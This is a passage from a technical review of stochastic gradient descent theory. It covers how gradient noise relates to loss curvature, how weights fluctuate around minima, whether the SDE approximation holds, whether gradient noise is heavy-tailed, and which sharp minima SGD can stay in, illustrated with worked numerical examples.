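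Two simple cases show the effect. Suppose half the examples have curvature 10 along one direction and the other half have curvature 1 along another. The curvatures of the training loss are 5 and 0.5, while the averages of the squared curvatures are 50 and 0.5. The curvature differs tenfold and the noise a hundredfold, so γ = 2. Now suppose every example has curvature 10, with ten elevenths of them curving along the first direction and the rest along the second. The curvatures of the loss are 9.1 and 0.91, and the averages of the squares are 91 and 9.1. Both differ tenfold, so γ = 1.

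This relation depends on the labels, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as independent of the form of the loss. Step 3 fails if the paired examples have different labels, and noisy continuous labels always differ. In the two-weight regression with label noise, the averages of the squares are 301 and 1.03, which gives γ = 1.23, but the exact noise is proportional to H, so γ is 1. In the mean-estimation example of Thomas and colleagues, every per-sample Hessian is the identity matrix, so the formula implies isotropic noise, but the true variances differ by a factor of 100.

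The assumption about τ² can also fail. At an interpolating minimum of a squared loss, both examples in a pair have zero loss, so the weight change that links them must lie in a direction where the first example's loss is flat. The true noise is zero at such a minimum, but the formula gives a nonzero value when τ² is positive.

### The exponent within a layer

To test the formula, Zhang and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, usually with 2,000 images per class. They analysed one fully connected layer of about 2,500 weights in each network, typically using the 1,000 steepest directions. They trained with cross-entropy until the network classified every training image correctly, and with squared loss until training accuracy exceeded 95%. They computed the squared loss on output probabilities, so it differs somewhat from the loss in the derivations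 above.

They first checked whether C and H have the same eigenvectors. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they took the 100 eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues and computed the correlation between the noise along each pair. The average absolute correlation was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after they randomly rotated C, keeping its eigenvalues the same. The noise along different eigenvectors is therefore almost uncorrelated.

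C and H agree least in the steepest directions, where the remaining correlations are concentrated. A standard test computes the size of CH − HC, which is zero when C and H share eigenvectors. By this test, C can be no closer to sharing H's eigenvectors than a randomly rotated C. Zhang and colleagues point out that the test multiplies each off-diagonal entry by the difference between two curvatures, which exaggerates the entries that involve steep directions. That is true, but a theory about escape from sharp minima depends on those directions.

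Within each layer, a power law fitted the relation between noise and curvature with R² above 0.99. The table gives the exponents for networks trained on ten classes. The predicted values come from the second-moment formula.

| Network and data | Squared loss: measured γ | Squared loss: predicted γ | Cross-entropy: measured γ | Cross-entropy: predicted γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
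| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The measured exponents, including those from runs with three and six classes, ranged from 0.96 to 1.12 for squared loss and from 1.08 to 1.51 for cross-entropy. Ten times the curvature comes with 12 times the noise variance at an exponent of 1.08 and 32 times at 1.51. Noise variance is therefore roughly proportional to curvature for squared loss and for one of the cross-entropy networks, but not for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10.

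The exponent also varies for a given network. With cross-entropy, it rose gradually during training and shifted when the batch size or learning rate changed. In a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, it fell from 1.39 in the first layer to 1.11 in the last. When Zhang and colleagues analysed all four layers together, the points no longer lay on one line, partly because the layers have different exponents and partly because H also has large entries that link weights in different layers. The average of the squared per-sample Hessians still tracked the noise. A single γ for a whole network therefore has no clear meaning, even where the second-moment formula works.

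### Why the exponent should lie between 1 and 2

Zhang and colleagues also proved limits on γ, starting from the second-moment formula. Suppose an example's Hessian Hᵢ has nonnegative eigenvalues κ₁, κ₂ and so on. For any unit vector v, vᵀHᵢv is a weighted average of these eigenvalues, and vᵀHᵢ²v is the average of their squares with the same weights.

The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Applying this to the eigenvalues of each example, and then to the examples, shows that hⱼ² is at most the average of vⱼᵀHᵢ²vⱼ. In the other direction, if no eigenvalue of any example exceeds κ_max, each κ² is at most κ_max·κ, so the average of the squares is at most κ_max·hⱼ. Together these give

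(τ²/2B) hⱼ² ≤ cⱼ ≤ (τ²/2B) κ_max hⱼ

If the power law held down to arbitrarily small curvatures, an exponent above 2 would eventually put the noise below the lower limit, and an exponent below 1 would put it above the upper limit.

Real fits cover a finite range of curvatures, so the limits on the exponent are looser. If κ_max is ten times the largest hⱼ and the curvatures span a factor of 1,000, the two inequalities allow any exponent from 0.67 to 2.33. The measured values of 0.96 and 0.98 fall within this range. But the proof alone doesn't explain why the measurements stay so close to the interval from 1 to 2.

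The condition that no eigenvalue is negative can hold even far from a minimum. The networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero, so their outputs are piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer. Because cross-entropy is a convex function of the outputs, each example's Hessian within the layer has no negative eigenvalues. This may be why the exponents stayed between 1 and 2 well before training had converged.

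For the same reason, H within one layer of these cross-entropy networks is exactly the Fisher matrix. When γ differs from 1, it must be because the noise, which depends on the actual labels, differs from the Fisher matrix.

### The suppression experiment

Squared loss and cross-entropy give different exponents, and Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause by altering the per-sample Hessians of 200 examples. They first kept each Hessian's largest eigenvalue and shrank the others by a factor of 100,000. C and H hardly changed when recomputed from the altered matrices. Each example therefore behaves almost as if its loss curved in only one direction u, with curvature κ.

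The noise along vⱼ is then proportional to the average of κ²(u·vⱼ)², and the curvature is the average of κ(u·vⱼ)². If κ is unrelated to the direction of u, both are proportional to the average of (u·vⱼ)², and γ is 1. If u tends to point along the steepest directions of H for the examples with the largest κ, the noise grows faster than the curvature, and γ is above 1.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues kept only the examples with large κ and replaced each κ with the group's mean. In the fully connected CIFAR-10 network with cross-entropy, this left 36 of the 200 examples and lowered the exponent from about 1.4 to 1. In an MNIST network with squared loss, it left 33 examples, and the exponent stayed near 1.

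After the replacement, all the remaining examples have the same κ, so the average of κ²(u·vⱼ)² is κ times the average of κ(u·vⱼ)². The altered noise is therefore proportional to the altered curvature whatever the data, and the exponent of 1 is not evidence by itself. The replacement changed the noise and curvature matrices only slightly with squared loss but a lot with cross-entropy, which supports the view that κ and direction are nearly unrelated under squared loss and related under cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues leave open why the two losses differ.

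### Do the units rule out proportionality?

Zhang and colleagues also object to C ∝ H because noise and curvature scale differently with the loss. The constant of proportionality must therefore have units of loss, and they conclude that strict proportionality would depend on the loss's arbitrary scale.

This is a good argument against a universal constant but not against proportionality. In the squared-loss formula C ≈ 2L·H/B, the factor 2L has the missing units and changes with the scale of the loss as required.

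Units also don't determine γ. Rescaling the loss shifts all the points on logarithmic axes by the same amount, so the slope of the line through them stays the same. The case for an exponent above 1 therefore rests on the measurements.

### Diffusion models

Ding, Quan and Tu (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, extended the comparison to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Researchers train these networks by adding noise to real images and having the network estimate the added noise, with a squared-error loss.

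Their theoretical argument considers whole paths between an image and pure noise. For each path, let s be the logarithm of its probability under the real noising process divided by its probability under the model. The model's probabilities add up to 1 over all paths, so the average of e^(−s) is 1 for any weights. Expanding this identity shows that the average of s is half its variance plus higher-order terms. The average of s is also proportional to the training loss, so differentiating twice with respect to the weights equates H, up to a constant factor, with the covariance of the path gradients plus some further terms.

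The argument holds for any architecture, but it closely resembles the Fisher argument for log-likelihood losses, which also starts from the fact that probabilities sum to 1. The further terms vanish when the model reproduces the data exactly, but need not be small while the model is still inaccurate.

Ding and colleagues trained a U-Net, a convolutional network with some attention layers, on CIFAR-10. They computed exact Hessians for blocks of about 1,000 weights from fully connected, convolutional, attention and normalisation layers. The noise grew with the curvature in all four layer types. The exponent was about 1 across all the layers together, but smaller within each layer. The traces of C and H fell together during training.

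These exponents don't fit the range from 1 to 2 that Zhang and colleagues derived for single layers. The pattern is almost the reverse of that in the classifiers, which had clean exponents of at least about 1 within layers but no common line across them. One possible reason is that the targets in diffusion training are random. Two similar noisy images usually have different targets, so training lacks the pairs with equal labels that activity-weight duality needs. The squared-loss formula fits the trend across layers better, since every layer shares the factor 2L/B, but it doesn't explain exponents below 1 within a layer.

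### Transformers and larger networks

For large language models, the available measurements mostly concern the Hessian. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reported power-law Hessian spectra in well-trained convolutional networks and language models. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues for models with up to 70 billion weights by multiplying H by random vectors, without storing the matrix. Exact Hessians are still limited to small blocks of weights, as *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) explains.

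A power law in H does not establish one in C. Xie, Tang and colleagues found the reverse case in untrained networks, where C followed a power law but H did not. They named large transformers as future work. Zhang and colleagues expect their relation to hold in transformers, with exponents that depend on the layer, but they tested only fully connected and convolutional networks. Of the comparisons of C with H described here, only the one by Ding and colleagues includes attention layers, and it uses an image model whose training objective differs from that of a language model.

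The size of the matrices does not rule out a direct test. Projecting the gradients of many batches onto a known direction and computing the variance of the results measures the noise along it, without forming C. Finding the directions is harder, because the comparison needs the eigenvectors, at least for the steepest directions, and an estimated distribution of eigenvalues doesn't supply them.

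## How do weights fluctuate around a minimum?

With a constant learning rate, SGD keeps moving around a minimum instead of settling there. Each batch pushes the weights slightly away from the minimum, and the slope of the loss pulls them back. Once these effects balance, the spread of the weights stays steady. The SDE gives a simple formula for this spread, but measurements on trained networks do not always agree with it.

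### The variance in a quadratic bowl

Take one eigenvector of H with curvature h, and let c be the variance of the batch gradient along it. Write δ for the displacement from the minimum in this direction. If c is constant, the SDE becomes

dδ = −hδ dt + √(ηc) dW

In a short time dt, the pull towards the minimum multiplies δ by 1 − h dt, which lowers its variance V by 2hV dt. The random pushes raise V by ηc dt. The variance therefore changes at the rate ηc − 2hV, and it settles at

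V = ηc/(2h)

If the noise is proportional to the curvature, c = Kh, then h cancels and V = ηK/2. The weights therefore spread equally far in every direction, even though the noise is anisotropic.

The table applies the formula to the two-weight regression with η = 0.01 and B = 10. The lower row replaces the actual noise with isotropic noise of the same total variance, 1.01.

| Noise | c, steep direction (h = 10) | c, shallow direction (h = 0.1) | V, steep direction | V, shallow direction |
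|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to H | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Isotropic | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.00025 | 0.025 |

The variances in the upper row are equal because the steep direction gains a hundred times more variance per step but accumulates it over a hundred times fewer steps. Each step adds η²c to the variance, which is 0.0001 in the steep direction and 0.000001 in the shallow one. In the steep direction, the loss pulls the weight back toward the minimum by 10% per step, so only noise from the last few steps matters. In the shallow direction it pulls the weight back by 0.1% per step, so noise from hundreds of steps accumulates. The variance equals the amount added per step times 1/(2ηh), which is 5 in the steep direction and 500 in the shallow one.

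The two kinds of noise raise the average loss equally. The excess loss from one direction is ½hV = ηc/4, so the total is η/4 times the trace of C, or 0.0025 in both rows. The shape of the noise affects only which directions contribute. If C = H/B, the excess is η/(4B) times the trace of H, so SGD has a higher average excess loss around a sharper minimum, as measured by the trace of H.

If the noise variance c grows faster than the curvature h, so that c = Kh^γ with γ above 1, then the weight variance is V = ½ηKh^(γ−1) and the weights spread further in steeper directions. With an exponent of 1.51, the largest that Zhang and colleagues measured within a layer, a direction with ten times the curvature has 3.2 times the weight variance. With an exponent of 1.08, it has only 1.2 times the variance.

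The formula gives the long-run variance, which takes many steps to reach in flat directions. When a run on the two-weight regression starts at the minimum, the variance in the steep direction almost reaches its long-run value within 20 steps, but the variance in the shallow direction is only 18% of its long-run value after 100 steps. Where h is zero, V grows by η²c per step without limit.

### Larger variance in sharper directions

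Feng and Tu (*How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, 2020; published in PNAS in 2021) reported that weights vary much more in sharp directions than in flat ones. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST until the loss changed only slowly, then recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers for ten epochs (passes through the training data).

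They analysed the recording with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the weights varied most, then the perpendicular direction with the next most variation, and so on. In the leading direction the weights drifted steadily, amplifying the difference between the outputs for the right and wrong classes, which slowly lowers a cross-entropy loss. In the other directions the weights moved randomly, and 35 of these directions accounted for more than 90% of the random variance.

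For each direction, Feng and Tu also measured the width F of the region in which the loss stays below e ≈ 2.7 times its value at the centre. For several batch sizes and learning rates, the variance V fell roughly as F⁻⁴, which is the inverse variance-flatness relation. Since the curvature h is proportional to 1/F², V grows roughly as h². In a physical system at constant temperature, the noise has the same strength everywhere, so the weights would spread furthest in flat directions, as in the isotropic row of the table. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) therefore treats the finding as an anomaly.

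Noise that grows with curvature is not enough to explain why the weight variance V grows as h², where h is the curvature. The SDE gives this scaling only if the noise variance grows as h³, but the measured exponents for single layers of classifiers lie between about 1 and 1.5.

In their own explanation, Feng and Tu modelled each batch's loss as a bowl whose minimum lies at a random distance from the minimum of the training loss. In flatter directions, these minima are more widely scattered, but each batch pulls on the weights more weakly. With the scatter and curvature they measured, the variance of the gradient noise is proportional to 1/F², and so to h. They also assumed that the observation time is too short for the pull back to the centre to affect the weights, so V is proportional to the noise variance. The theory therefore gives an exponent of 2 in F, but they measured 4. They attributed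 the gap to the approximations in their theory.

Gross and colleagues looked for a derivation in deep linear networks, where they model the weights of each layer with a continuous-time equation.

### Correlated batches within an epoch

The SDE treats the noise in different steps as independent. But most training shuffles the data and uses every example once per epoch, so its noise is correlated across steps. Kühn and Rosenow (2023) worked out how this affects the weights in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

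Suppose the weights hardly move during an epoch of M = N/B batches. The average of the M batch gradients is then the full gradient, so the noise of the M batches adds up to zero. If the noise of one batch pushes the weights to the right, each of the other batches has noise that pushes them, on average, slightly to the left. The correlation between the noise of any two batches in the same epoch is −1/(M − 1).

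This is tiny for a single pair, but it matters in flat directions because many pushes accumulate there. With independent batches and no curvature, the weights would perform a random walk whose variance after k steps is η²ck. Under epoch-based sampling, the walk returns to its starting point at the end of each epoch. Its variance is largest in the middle of the epoch and averages about η²cM/6. In steep directions the weights forget each push long before the epoch ends, so the correlation makes little difference and the SDE's ηc/(2h) still holds. The two formulas agree at the crossover curvature

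h = 3/(ηM)

Above it, noise proportional to curvature gives equal variance in all directions. Below it, V is proportional to c, and therefore to h.

In the two-weight regression with 10,000 training examples, M is 1,000 and the crossover curvature is 0.3, between the two curvatures of 10 and 0.1. Kühn and Rosenow's exact formula gives variances of 0.00052 in the steep direction and 0.00013 in the shallow one. The variance is now four times larger in the steep direction, although the noise is exactly proportional to H.

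Kühn and Rosenow tested the theory on a LeNet with about 137,000 weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with batches of 50 and with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. Momentum multiplies the crossover curvature by 1 − β. With β = 0.9 and a final learning rate of 0.0007, the crossover was about 0.43. They recorded the weights for another 20 epochs along the 5,000 eigenvectors of H with the highest curvature, only 35 of which were above the crossover.

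Subtracting the average velocity corrected for the weights' remaining drift at this stage. Below the crossover, the variance then grew as h^1.08, close to the predicted exponent of 1. In a ResNet-20, a deeper convolutional network, the exponent was 0.82 ± 0.10 over the 400 steepest directions. Averaging over all 5,000 directions also showed the correlation between batches directly.

In the most convincing test, they changed only the sampling, drawing every batch independently from the whole training set. The correlation disappeared, and the weight variance became constant over a much wider range of curvatures. The variance still fell in the flattest directions, where 20,000 steps are too few to reach the long-run value. Epoch-based sampling also makes the loss fluctuate less. Over the 5,000 directions, their theory predicts 62% less fluctuation than if the variance were equal in all directions.

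This explains a variance proportional to h, but Feng and Tu found roughly h². Kühn and Rosenow attribute much of the remaining difference to the PCA. With thousands of directions and a limited number of strongly correlated steps, the weights wander further in some directions than in others by chance, and PCA picks out those directions. To show this, they simulated SGD for 12,000 steps in a 2,500-dimensional bowl with the same curvature and noise in every direction. The variances were strongly unequal along the PCA directions but not along the original coordinates.

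They also measured the variance of the 450 weights in LeNet's first convolutional layer, which grew as h^1.02 along the eigenvectors of H and as h^1.54 along the PCA directions. PCA therefore inflates the exponent, though not as far as 2 in this network.

### Steep directions in a language model

Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, measured the spread of the weights in a NanoGPT language model with 6.6 million weights. They started 50 independent runs from the same point near a minimum, sampled batches with replacement, and computed the variance across runs along the 20 steepest directions. For each of three learning rates η from 0.001 to 0.01, the variance levelled off at nearly the same value in all 20 directions, and that value was proportional to η. The SDE gives the same result when noise is proportional to curvature.

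The spread of the weights along nearly flat directions didn't level off within the observed time. The SDE gives the same behaviour when h is close to zero, so this result doesn't distinguish real SGD from the SDE. Epoch-based sampling would limit this spreading, however, and Ignashin and colleagues list their use of sampling with replacement as a limitation. The weights may still spread along flat directions under epoch-based sampling. Kühn and Rosenow found that the average drift changes over periods longer than 20 epochs, which could raise the variance above their prediction.

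### What the approximation theorem guarantees

Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, proved that the SDE is a weak approximation of SGD, meaning that it approximates averages over many runs, not individual paths. Up to a fixed training time T, the average of any smooth function of the weights, such as the loss, over many runs of SGD differs from its average over many solutions of the SDE by at most a constant times η.

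This guarantee is weaker than it may look:

- The constant can be large, so the theorem doesn't say whether η = 0.1 is small enough for a given network.
- The constant can also grow with T, while the stationary variance describes the limit of unlimited time.
- The variance ηc/(2h) is itself proportional to η, so an error proportional to η could be as large as the variance. Gradient flow, the equation with no noise term at all, also has an error proportional to η.

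Adding −(η/4)∇‖∇L‖² to the drift gives a more accurate equation, reducing the error to a constant times η² (*A continuous-time analysis of distributed stochastic gradient*, 2018). This is enough to justify ηc/(2h) as the leading term for small steps. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) acknowledges that the approximation can fail when steps are large or when the gradient and the noise covariance do not meet certain conditions, but argues that SDEs serve mainly to simplify and to build intuition, for which extra accuracy adds little.

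### Testing the SDE on real networks

The direct test would be to simulate the SDE for a real network and compare it with SGD. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, note that this appears computationally infeasible, because an accurate simulation needs very many tiny steps. Shrinking η and B in proportion keeps η/B fixed but doesn't solve the problem, because the noise in small batches can be far from Gaussian, and the limit may then be a process with sudden jumps instead of the SDE.

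They therefore developed a simulation that needs less computation, called SVAG (stochastic variance amplified gradient). It divides the learning rate by a number ℓ and takes ℓ times as many steps. To keep the noise at the right strength, each step combines the gradients of two independent batches with weights that add up to 1 and whose squares add up to ℓ. For ℓ = 5 the weights are 2 and −1, which leave the average gradient unchanged (2 − 1 = 1) and make the noise covariance 5C (4 + 1 = 5). Five such steps at η/5 add noise with covariance 5 × (η/5)² × 5C = η²C, the same as one SGD step. SVAG is the same as SGD when ℓ = 1 and approaches the SDE as ℓ grows, so if the results hardly change with ℓ, the SDE is a good model of SGD.

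*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022), which extends SVAG to other optimisers, notes that small values of ℓ are enough for a good approximation. *Global Convergence of SGD On Two Layer Neural Nets* (2022) describes the original experiments as evidence that the SDE tracks SGD on real networks. Despite this agreement, the SDE could still get the weight variance wrong, because its weights can fluctuate far too little along a few steep directions without much effect on a network's accuracy.

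### The variance at finite step size

For SGD itself, the variance in a quadratic bowl needs no differential equation. One step turns δ into (1 − ηh)δ − ηξ, where ξ is the noise along this direction. If the noise is independent of δ, the variance after the step is (1 − ηh)²V + η²c. Setting this equal to V gives

V = ηc/(h(2 − ηh))

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved the general version, in which V is the full covariance matrix of the weights:

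HV + VH − ηHVH = ηC

The SDE lacks the term ηHVH because it keeps the −2ηh in (1 − ηh)² = 1 − 2ηh + η²h² but drops the η²h². The result depends only on the covariance of the noise, so the noise does not have to be Gaussian.

The next table shows how much this matters, with all variances given as multiples of the SDE's value, ηc/(2h). The middle column uses the SDE with the extra drift term, which changes the pull from h to h(1 + ηh/2).

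| ηh | SDE with extra drift term | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 0.51 | 20 |

In the two-weight regression with η = 0.01, ηh is 0.1 in the steep direction and the SDE's variance is off by 5%. As ηh approaches 2, the variance of SGD grows without limit, while that of the SDE stays finite. Adding the extra drift term makes the SDE's stationary variance less accurate. The term corrects how fast the average displacement decays, but the SDE still adds noise gradually, so part of it decays within the step, while SGD adds it all at once.

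If c is proportional to h, the exact formula also gives a larger variance in steeper directions. This contributes to an inverse variance-flatness relation only where ηh is not small, so it can't explain the trend that Feng and Tu or Kühn and Rosenow found across much flatter directions.

The steepest directions of real networks are often in the range where the SDE fails. Schmid and Murray point out that training with the full gradient typically raises the largest eigenvalue of H until it hovers near 2/η, and that with SGD it hovers somewhat below that. They also cite experiments in which simulated SDEs did not stabilise at the curvature where SGD did.

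### Noise that grows away from the minimum

The formulas so far assume that the noise stays the same as the weights move. In the two-weight regression, however, the noise is much larger up the steep side of the bowl than at the bottom. Ignashin and colleagues use a toy model with one weight to show what happens then. Each batch has a random gradient at the minimum with variance d, and a random curvature with mean λ and variance Γ. At displacement δ the noise variance is therefore d + Γδ². The long-run variances are

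SGD: V = ηd/(λ(2 − ηλ) − ηΓ)

SDE: V = ηd/(2λ − ηΓ)

With η = 0.5, λ = 1, d = 1 and Γ = 0, the variance is 0.33 for SGD and 0.25 for the SDE. With Γ = 2, it is 1 for SGD and 0.5 for the SDE. With Γ = 3.5, the SDE still gives a finite variance of 2, but the variance of SGD grows by about 12% per step. This happens even though ηλ is 0.5, well below 2, the value at which SGD diverges with constant noise. A simulation of the SDE would therefore make the minimum look stable when the variance of SGD grows without limit.

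The two-weight regression is close to this toy model along the steep direction. For Gaussian inputs, a batch's curvature has variance 2h²/B. With η = 0.05 and B = 1, the weight variance in the steep direction is 0.10 for SGD and 0.05 for the SDE with the correct, position-dependent noise. The SDE with constant noise gives 0.025, a quarter of the SGD value.

Ignashin and colleagues conclude that SGD should be modelled as deterministic motion in a landscape that changes with every batch, rather than as Brownian motion in a fixed landscape. They trace the mismatch to a term containing the squared gradient, which the SDE drops even though it is formally as large as the noise term the SDE keeps. Near a minimum with constant noise, the average squared gradient is h²V, or about ηh/2 times the noise variance c, so the term is negligible in flat directions and important in steep ones. They also show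 that adding the squared gradient to the noise variance in the SDE reproduces the exact result for the toy model.

In their language model, the SDE underestimated the variance along the steepest directions, and the gap widened as η increased from 0.001 to 0.01. The discrete formula stayed close to the measurements. They fitted its one free constant at the smallest learning rate and reused it for the other two.

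### Equations for the mean and the covariance

The exact formulas above apply to a quadratic bowl at the end of training. Schmid and Murray wanted equations that also describe the way there and that hold for general losses. They follow the average position of many SGD runs and the covariance V of the runs around it, and drop higher moments of the distribution. For a quadratic loss, their equation for the covariance amounts to

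(change in V per unit of time) = −(HV + VH) + η⟨H_b V H_b⟩ + ηC

Here H_b is the Hessian of one batch, the angle brackets average over batches, and C is the noise covariance at the average position. The change in V includes a small correction because SGD moves in discrete steps. The middle term contains the ηHVH term missing from the SDE, plus a contribution from curvature that varies between batches. Without that variation, the long-run solution is the exact solution found by Liu and colleagues, including the divergence at ηh = 2. For other losses, the equation gains terms with higher derivatives.

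They tested the equations on a two-layer linear network with eight weights, trained 800 times from the same starting point. The equations correctly predicted when the covariance rose and fell during training, but overestimated its peaks. The overestimate grew as the batches became smaller and the distribution of the weights became less Gaussian.

They also tested a small nonlinear network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, starting 256 runs from a common point partway through training and following them for 200 steps. At low and moderate noise, the equations predicted the total variance of the weights to within 10%, although this variance ranged over two orders of magnitude. At high noise the predictions failed. The method needs the full covariance matrix and full Hessians, so the networks had at most a few thousand weights. It is unclear whether the same limits apply to larger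 networks.

### Heavy-tailed or Gaussian noise?

All the formulas for V assume that the noise has finite variance. Şimşekli and colleagues questioned this in 2019, arguing that gradient noise follows a heavy-tailed stable distribution, in which very large values are so common that the variance is infinite. Averaging doesn't make such noise Gaussian. If they were right, the covariance C would not exist, and the weights would make occasional long jumps instead of wandering gradually.

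Their evidence came from noise pooled across weights, and Xie and colleagues objected that pooling assumes isotropic noise. Suppose 99% of the weights have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the other 1% have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 30. About one pooled value in 300 then exceeds 30 in size. A single Gaussian with the same overall variance would almost never produce such a value, so the pooled noise looks heavy-tailed even though each weight's noise is Gaussian.

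Xie and colleagues' own evidence for near-Gaussian noise came from the length of the noise vector in different batches. They saw a similar pattern in ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. But the length of a vector with many entries is not a sensitive test of whether its individual entries are Gaussian, so the later test of single weights in LeNet is better evidence for their view.

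In theory, too, the average gradient over a large enough batch is nearly Gaussian, because a training set is finite and the gradients of its examples therefore have a finite variance. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* links the speed of convergence to a Gaussian to the kurtosis of the noise, which is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance and equals 3 for a Gaussian. In the two-weight regression, the gradient of a single example at the minimum is a product of two Gaussians and has a kurtosis of 9. The kurtosis falls to 3.6 for batches of 10 and to 3.06 for batches of 100.

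However, finite variance alone does not make gradient noise Gaussian when batches are small. If one example in 50,000 has an enormous gradient, most batches miss it, and the few that include it give the weights a huge push. Xie and colleagues leave open whether heavy-tailed noise is the better model for batches of about one example.

The weights can have a heavy-tailed distribution even if the gradient noise is Gaussian, because the noise grows with the distance from the minimum. In the toy model of Ignashin and colleagues with Γ = 3.5 and Gaussian random curvature, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by a random factor. In a typical run, these factors shrink the displacement over time, so most runs stay near the minimum. Occasionally, several large factors in a row move the weights far away. The average distance from the minimum is finite, but the average squared distance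 is infinite.

Schmid and Murray found signs of this in their nonlinear network. They estimated how heavy-tailed the distribution of the loss across runs was during the first 50 steps, and their predictions of the weight variance became less accurate as the tails became heavier. In these experiments, heavy tails appeared at small batch sizes, where the SDE and the equations for the mean and covariance are both least reliable.

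## Which minima are too sharp for SGD to stay in?

At a minimum that fits every training example, the gradient noise is zero, so SGD that starts exactly there never moves. SGD that starts a small distance away may return, or it may overshoot the minimum by more and more until it leaves, in which case the minimum is unstable. The displacement from an unstable minimum grows on average at every step, so SGD can leave without a rare series of noisy steps that pushes it over a barrier.

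### Instability with one weight

Take a single weight at displacement δ from an interpolating minimum. Example i has loss ½hᵢδ², where hᵢ is its curvature. The curvatures have mean h, which is the curvature of the training loss, and variance s² across examples. The curvature a of a batch averages B of them, so it has mean h and variance s²/B. One step of SGD turns δ into (1 − ηa)δ. On average, the square of this factor is

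1 − 2ηh + η²(h² + s²/B)

Each batch is independent of the earlier ones, so the expected value of δ² changes by this factor at every step. It stays bounded only if

η(h² + s²/B) ≤ 2h

This is the condition for mean-square stability. Dividing it by h gives h ≤ 2/(η(1 + κ/B)), where κ = s²/h². Schmid and Murray predict the threshold in this form. With the full batch, the variance term vanishes and the condition becomes h ≤ 2/η.

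Suppose half the examples have curvature 0 and half have curvature 2. Then h and s² are both 1, and the largest stable learning rate depends on the batch size as follows.

| Batch size B | Largest stable η |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.88 |
| 64 | 1.97 |
| Full batch | 2 |

At η = 1.5 and B = 1, an example with curvature 0 leaves δ unchanged and an example with curvature 2 multiplies it by −2, so the expected value of δ² is multiplied by 2.5 at each step. Full-batch gradient descent with the same η multiplies δ by −0.5 at each step and converges.

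A minimum where every example has curvature 1 has the same h but is stable up to η = 2 at any batch size. Stability under SGD therefore depends on how much the curvature varies across examples as well as on its average. The stability condition can be written as s²/B ≤ 2h/η − h². The right-hand side is at most 1/η², so s can be at most √B/η for any h.

As in the toy model of Ignashin and colleagues, the expected square can grow even though most runs stay close to the minimum. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) give an example with per-sample curvatures 1 and 3, η = 1 and B = 1. Each step multiplies δ by 0 or −2 with equal probability. After ten steps, on average 1,023 runs out of 1,024 are exactly at the minimum, and the remaining one is 1,024 times as far away as it started. The expected square has therefore grown 1,024-fold, although each run eventually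 reaches the minimum with probability 1.

Lyapunov stability describes the typical run instead. It requires the average of log|1 − ηa| to be negative, so that the displacement shrinks in the long run. Mean-square stability implies Lyapunov stability, but not the reverse, as the example shows. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the Lyapunov condition for interpolating minima and treats it as the correct extension of the condition for gradient descent. Most work on sharpness uses the mean-square condition, which is stricter and easier to calculate with.

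### Many weights

With many weights, a step near an interpolating minimum turns the displacement vector δ into (I − ηH_b)δ, where I is the identity matrix and H_b is the Hessian of the batch. The expected squared length after the step is

δᵀ[(I − ηH)² + (η²/B)Q]δ, where Q is the average of Hᵢ² minus H²

If no eigenvalue of the matrix in square brackets exceeds 1, the expected distance cannot grow. Wu, Ma and E introduced a condition of this kind in 2018, in which Q measures how much the per-sample Hessians differ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability, since a displacement may lengthen in one step and shrink in later ones.

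*Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) uses this idea to explain an experiment on Fashion-MNIST. Gradient descent trained a network almost to completion, and then SGD took over. SGD moved away from the nearby minimum and converged to a different global minimum with a slightly smaller test error. The survey attributes this to the first minimum being stable for gradient descent but not for SGD.

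An exact condition has to track the whole matrix of second moments of δ, which is as large as the Hessian. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, found a simpler description of the threshold. SGD has the same threshold as an algorithm that, at each step, uses one example with probability about 1/B and the full batch otherwise. With one weight, for example, both algorithms have the expected squared factor (1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B. Mulayoff and Michaeli conclude that reducing the batch size can only lower the threshold, and that at moderate batch sizes it is very close to that of gradient descent.

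### A limit on the Frobenius norm

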